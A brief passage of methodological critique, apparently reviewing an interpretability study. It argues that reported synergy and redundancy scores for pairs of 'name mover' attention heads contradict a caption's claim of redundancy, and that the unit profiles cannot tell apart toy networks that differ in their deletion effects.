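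The results for pairs are harder to interpret. A caption describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but pairs of name movers average higher for synergy (0.272) than for redundancy (0.165). Each pair's score is the largest interaction of that kind in any combination of the other heads, so one unusual combination can determine it.

The profile also omits the unit's effect when it comes last. Every unit has the profile (0, 0, 1) both when the output needs any two of three units and when it needs all three. The deletion effect is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, so one extra comparison is enough to distinguish them.
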